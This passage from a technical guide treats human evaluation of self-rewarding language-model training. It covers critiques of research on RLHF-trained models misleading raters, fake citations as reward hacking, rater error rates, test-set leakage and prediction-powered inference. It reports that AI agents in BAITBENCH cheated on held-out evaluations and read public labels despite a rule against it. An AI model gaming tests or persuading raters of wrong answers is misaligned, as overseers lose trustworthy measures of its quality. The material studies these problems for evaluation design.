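Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training setup produced much of this effect. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged 86 to 88 percent of them insufficient to determine the answer.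 A model that can't find the answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. When they re-ran the original code, their trained models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with complete passages and a newer model prompted to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

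According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because human evaluators also work with limited information. The critique is still convincing about the reading task, since developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. It is weaker for the programming task, where the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

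Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model, so their results don't overturn the finding that raters approved more wrong answers after the model's training, even when they had the whole passage. Together, the two studies show that people can mistake a more persuasive model for a more accurate one, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

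Self-rewarding training could recreate the conditions that Chandna and colleagues criticise. A training judge that scores a factual answer from memory has no source to check it against, much like a reward model that isn't given the passage. If the writer doesn't know the answer either, arguing more convincingly may be the easiest way to score higher. Factual questions that M1 usually gets wrong are therefore a useful stratum.

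Citations carry a similar risk. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced, and that preference collection usually skips this expensive step.

### Helping raters catch errors

Expertise helps, but expert raters can still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They flagged 44 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments. They also revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17 percent) as when it was wrong (21 percent). These rates may not apply to people comparing two responses, because the experts were checking a judge's output, but developers shouldn't assume an expert will catch most errors.

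More time probably helps. The readers in the QuALITY experiment used all three minutes, which suggests that the limit constrained them, although Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people can answer these questions, but they were not reading an argument for the wrong answer.

In all three rounds of *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators treated dense text and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Mistakes of interpretation persisted in the third round, despite its more analytical instructions. Developers could instead give raters a specific task, such as opening two of the references and recording whether they support the claim.

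A reference answer helps most when a question has a definite correct answer. The reviewers in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* had the correct number, so a fluent argument could not easily mislead them about the result. Before anyone sees the models' responses to an open-ended question, an expert could list the facts that a good response must get right. Raters could also write their own answer first, as Zhou's model judge did, although that experiment did not test the method on people.

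Models can help raters by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases or criticising a response. Wen and colleagues note that most research on this kind of help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs from its internal activations. The method did little better than chance, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

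None of these remedies is certain to work, so developers should measure the raters' false-positive rate. They can collect wrong responses from M1 and M3 to questions with known answers and mix these with correct ones. If raters approve 30 percent of M1's wrong responses and 48 percent of M3's, a rise similar to the one on APPS, then M3's win rate on other questions may be inflated too. Detecting a rise of that size with 80 percent power takes about 114 wrong responses from each model.

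### How reuse spoils a set

Choosing settings by their results on a human evaluation set favours lucky results, as choosing checkpoints does, and with enough attempts luck can hide a real decline. For example, if 20 models each have a true win rate of 47 percent against M2, and developers test each with 250 votes, the best will show about 53 percent when the results vary independently. Reusing the same prompts makes the results vary together, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

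Reading the comparisons M3 lost causes a related problem. If a developer adjusts training until M3 handles those prompts well, the prompts have become a training target, even if the model never trains on them.

*BAITBENCH* includes a task designed to expose this kind of overfitting. The labels are coin flips unrelated to the data, so no legitimate method should score above 50 percent except by luck. Agents could repeatedly check their score on a public test set, but they never saw a second, held-out set. In runs the judges labelled as cheating, the median public score was 25 percentage points above the held-out score, compared with half a point in the other runs. Agents could also read the public labels, despite a rule against using them, so repeated scoring may not account for the whole gap.

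Test material can also leak through a shared source. In another *BAITBENCH* task, about 40 percent of the variation in the target came from measurable features, 40 percent from which source a row belonged to, and 20 percent from noise. A program that had memorised the sources could leave as little as 20 percent unexplained on the public test, but even the best program would leave about 60 percent unexplained on new sources. Preventing this leak in a human evaluation set means keeping all prompts from one user, document or template on the same side of the split.

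Near-duplicates are harder to find. Self-rewarding training uses model-written prompts, some of which may paraphrase test prompts. Prasad and colleagues note that text matching misses paraphrases, so developers should also search by meaning.

When AI agents run the experiments, telling them not to exploit the test set does little to stop them. Such warnings reduced the average cheating rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. An agent that tunes a self-rewarding run should therefore have no access to the prompts or votes reserved for the final check.

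### A working arrangement

Developers can divide the human work into parts with different rules for reuse. The sizes below come from the calculations above and in the previous section.

| Part | Suggested size | How developers use it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine set | About 360 random prompts, plus extra for each stratum | After every iteration, including to choose checkpoints | Statistical reasoning |
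| Sealed set | About 1,000 random prompts | Once, to compare the final model with M1 | Statistical reasoning, with *BAITBENCH* showing public and held-out scores parting |
| Fresh prompts | A quarter of the routine set each cycle | To replace prompts that have already guided decisions | Statistical reasoning |
| Repeated pairs | 100 old pairs | Each cycle, to check the raters | Statistical reasoning |
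| Known wrong responses | About 114 each from M1 and the newest model | To measure how often raters approve errors | The experiment by Wen and colleagues |

Experiments support the warnings in this arrangement more than the arrangement itself. The set sizes and the one-quarter replacement rate are starting points that developers should adjust to the decline they want to detect and how often they use the set.

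Developers can replace prompts and still compare iterations if they keep the model from each one. M1 and M2 can answer the new prompts too, and raters can judge all the responses in the same session.

Someone outside the training team should hold the sealed set and decide how large a decline is acceptable before collecting any votes. If the final model fails and developers train another, they need a new sealed set, because the first result has influenced their choices. The opened prompts can move to the routine set.

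For ratings on a scale, raters should score old responses again alongside the new ones, because scoring standards can change between rounds. Suppose M1 averaged 3.6 in January and M3 averages 3.5 in April. If the April raters give the same M1 responses an average of 3.3, scoring has become stricter, and M3 is ahead by 0.2 rather than behind by 0.1.

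## Combining a few human labels with many model judgments

Detecting a small decline takes hundreds of human judgments, and people are slower and more expensive than a model judge. Averaging the judge's scores over thousands of responses gives a precise estimate that may be badly biased, while averaging human scores over 200 responses avoids the judge's bias but is imprecise. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge scores many responses, people score a small random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall average.

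Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientific data such as galaxy images and protein structures. For a simple average, their formula is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used. This estimator is closely related to the method of control variates, which makes an estimate less noisy by subtracting a second quantity that rises and falls with it and whose average is well known. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, credit Chaganty and colleagues with using control variates in 2018 to combine human preferences with automatic metrics for machine translation.

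### Correcting the judge's average

Let $J$ be the judge's score for a response and $H$ the human score. The judge alone scores $N$ responses, and both the judge and people score another $n$. The estimate of the average human score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j)$$

The second term is the correction, which is the judge–human gap with its sign reversed.

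Suppose M3 answers 2,200 held-out prompts. Developers pick 200 of the responses at random for people to score from 0 to 5, and the judge scores all 2,200. The judge's average is 4.40 on the 2,000 responses that people did not score. On the other 200, the judge's average is 4.45 and the human average is 3.65, so the correction is −0.80. Adding this to 4.40 gives an estimate of 3.60.

The estimate is slightly lower than the human average of 3.65 because the judge scored the 200 responses 0.05 higher than the rest. This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly better responses.

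The two terms come from separate responses, so their variances add:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(H-J)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N}$$

If human scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and their correlation $r$ is 0.7, the variance of the difference is 1.44 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.7 × 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.736. The standard error is then 0.063.

| Estimate of M3's quality | Average | 95% interval |
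|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 responses | 4.40 | 4.36 to 4.44 |
| People alone, 200 responses | 3.65 | 3.48 to 3.82 |
| Both combined | 3.60 | 3.48 to 3.72 |

The judge's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but it is far from the human average. The combined estimate is as precise as an estimate from about 360 human scores.

Random sampling keeps the estimate unbiased, however bad the judge is. If every response has the same chance of going to the raters, the judge's average on the labelled responses will, over many draws, equal its average on the others. The judge's scores then cancel out of the formula, leaving the average that people would have given. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for accept-or-reject verdicts at any sample size, and gives its exact variance.

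The judge must also be independent of the labelled sample. If developers rewrite the judging prompt until the judge's scores match those 200 human scores, the gap between judge and human scores will shrink more on those 200 items than on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small.

### The best-case saving

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human scores alone, because subtracting its scores adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge's scores a weight, $\lambda$:

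$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

The bars are averages over the $n$ labelled or $N$ unlabelled responses. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so developers can choose the one that minimises the variance. With $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_J$ as the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, that weight and the resulting variance are

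$$\lambda = \frac{r\,\sigma_H}{\sigma_J\,(1+n/N)}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

As the number of judge scores grows without limit, $n/N$ goes to zero and the variance falls to $1-r^2$ times that of the human scores alone. The table shows how many human scores alone would give the same variance as 200 human scores combined with a judge's. The last column assumes the judge's scores vary as much as the human ones.

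| Correlation r | Best weight, unlimited judge scores | Best weight, 2,000 judge scores | Weight of 1, unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 | 218 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 259 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 361 | 333 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding the judge barely lowers the standard error with the best weight and raises it substantially with a weight of 1. Even at 0.7, the standard error falls by only 29 percent. The same factor applies to votes. Detecting a 55:45 split takes 783 decided human votes without the judge, about 587 with a judge at a correlation of 0.5, and about 399 at 0.7.

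### Savings in practice

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues counted, in six scientific applications, how many human or laboratory labels a test needed with and without a model's predictions. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with predictions and 449 without. In a study of gene expression, predictions reduced the number only from 900 to 764.

The savings were smaller for chatbot preferences. Boyeau and colleagues took about 16,000 human votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, treated most as unknown, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Combining the remaining human votes with the judge's verdicts estimated the models' strengths about as well as having 20 to 25 percent more human votes and no judge. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20 to 35 percent. If the formula for a simple average carries over to these strength ratings, these gains correspond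 to a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.5 between the judges' verdicts and the human votes.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a self-rewarding run, the training judge is the model under evaluation. Developers who use it to supplement human labels should therefore expect 200 human labels to give at most the precision of 400. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. A stronger external judge may save more labels.

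Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. Many judges of open-ended chat would not meet that standard. The threshold exists for a practical reason. In theory, the best weight never makes the estimate worse, but developers have to work out the weight from the labelled responses, and with few labels that weight can be far off. Arawjo's software pulls the weight towards a more stable value and reports nothing with fewer than 15 human labels.

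To plan a set before collecting labels, developers can use the R package that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

### Measuring drift with the correction

In a self-rewarding run, developers can also use the correction itself to measure drift. To do this, they recompute it at each iteration from new human scores of the new model's responses and track how it changes.

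Suppose M2 and M3 answer the same 2,200 prompts, and people score both models' responses to 200 of them. The training judge at each iteration is the model itself. The standard deviations and the correlation between judge and human scores are the same as before, and in each row the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Standard errors are in brackets, and those for the change use the formula for paired results.

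| | M2 | M3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 3.90 (0.018) | 4.40 (0.018) | +0.50 (0.018) |
| Judge–human gap | 0.20 (0.061) | 0.80 (0.061) | +0.60 (0.061) |
| Estimated human average | 3.70 (0.063) | 3.60 (0.063) | −0.10 (0.063) |

The gap widened by 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 0.72, so the drift is clear. M3 may be worse than M2, but the interval for the change in quality, −0.22 to +0.02, includes zero. Any rise in quality was far smaller than the 0.50 rise in the judge's scores. A developer could stop the run on this evidence or collect more labels. Detecting a fall in quality of 0.10 with 80 percent power would take about 630 human scores per model if they were combined with ten times as many judge scores, or about 1,130 human scores alone.

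A test on the judge's scores alone would show a highly significant improvement. Arawjo warns against such tests even when the judge agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo found that the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that even a small consistent bias looks significant when the judge's scores have little random noise. In one demonstration, a real judge produced a false finding that looked very significant, even though researchers would have described the judge as in "substantial agreement" with human raters.

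With a weight other than 1, the correction no longer equals the gap, because it subtracts the judge's score multiplied by that weight. Developers can recover the gap by subtracting the estimated human average from the judge's average. They need to do this at every iteration because the best weight also changes.

Measuring drift and measuring quality may call for different judges. Drift concerns the training judge, so developers have to calculate the gap from that judge's scores. To measure quality, they can combine the same human labels with scores from whichever judge correlates best with people, probably an external one.

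None of the experiments described above tested PPI on successive iterations of a self-rewarding model. Boyeau and colleagues evaluated models that had already finished training. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied PPI to search results, on a public benchmark and in a test on a live product. The mathematics doesn't depend on how a model was trained, but training can affect how many human labels PPI saves, because that depends on the correlation between human labels and model judgments.

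### When the judge or the responses change

A correction estimated from human labels on M2's responses may not hold for M3. In the example above, reusing M2's correction would give M3 a score of 4.40 − 0.20 = 4.20, while the fresh correction gives 3.60. The error of 0.60 is the drift that developers wanted to detect. Scoring more responses with the judge would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

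Some versions of PPI allow for changes in the data, but they assume a particular kind of change. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used human labels from 2013 to estimate how many plankton appeared in images from 2014. The share of plankton had changed between the two years, so they used a version that allows the share to change but assumes that plankton and debris each look the same as before. Self-rewarding training can break that assumption. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the wrong answers changed and the judge accepted far more of them.

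Old human labels may still be useful for setting a prior. *FAB-PPI* adds prior knowledge of how good the predictions are, which improves precision when the new data fit that prior. When the data don't fit, a suitable prior makes the method behave more like ordinary PPI. Developers could base the prior on the previous round's gap between human and model judgments, but they would still need fresh human labels.

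Fresh human labels keep the estimate unbiased, but if the judge becomes less informative, its verdicts replace fewer of those labels. Zhou's published error rates imply that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones fell from 0.28 before training to 0.09 after. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts from the judge, 200 checked answers would have given an estimate as precise as 217 checked answers without the judge before training, and about 202 after. By then the judge accepted almost every answer, so its verdicts did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. A judge that gives nearly every response a 5 has the same problem. The benefit of using the judge can therefore disappear when developers most need a precise estimate, and a set sized using M1's correlation may be too small for M3.

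Querying the judge several times per response and averaging the scores can recover some of the correlation with human ratings. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, gave more queries to the responses whose scores varied most. This matched the accuracy of the closest practical alternative with almost half the queries, and the more accurate averages correlated better with human ratings. But averaging won't correct a score that the judge consistently inflates.

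The last difficulty arises when developers choose responses to label because two judges disagree about them. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their method loses its guarantees if the labelled items aren't a random sample, because the correction then describes the unusual cases. The weighting used to correct an estimate of the judge's accuracy also corrects for this selection. If disputed responses make up 20 percent of the full set but half of the labels, each disputed label gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others gets 1.6. The PPI software package ppi_py accepts such weights.
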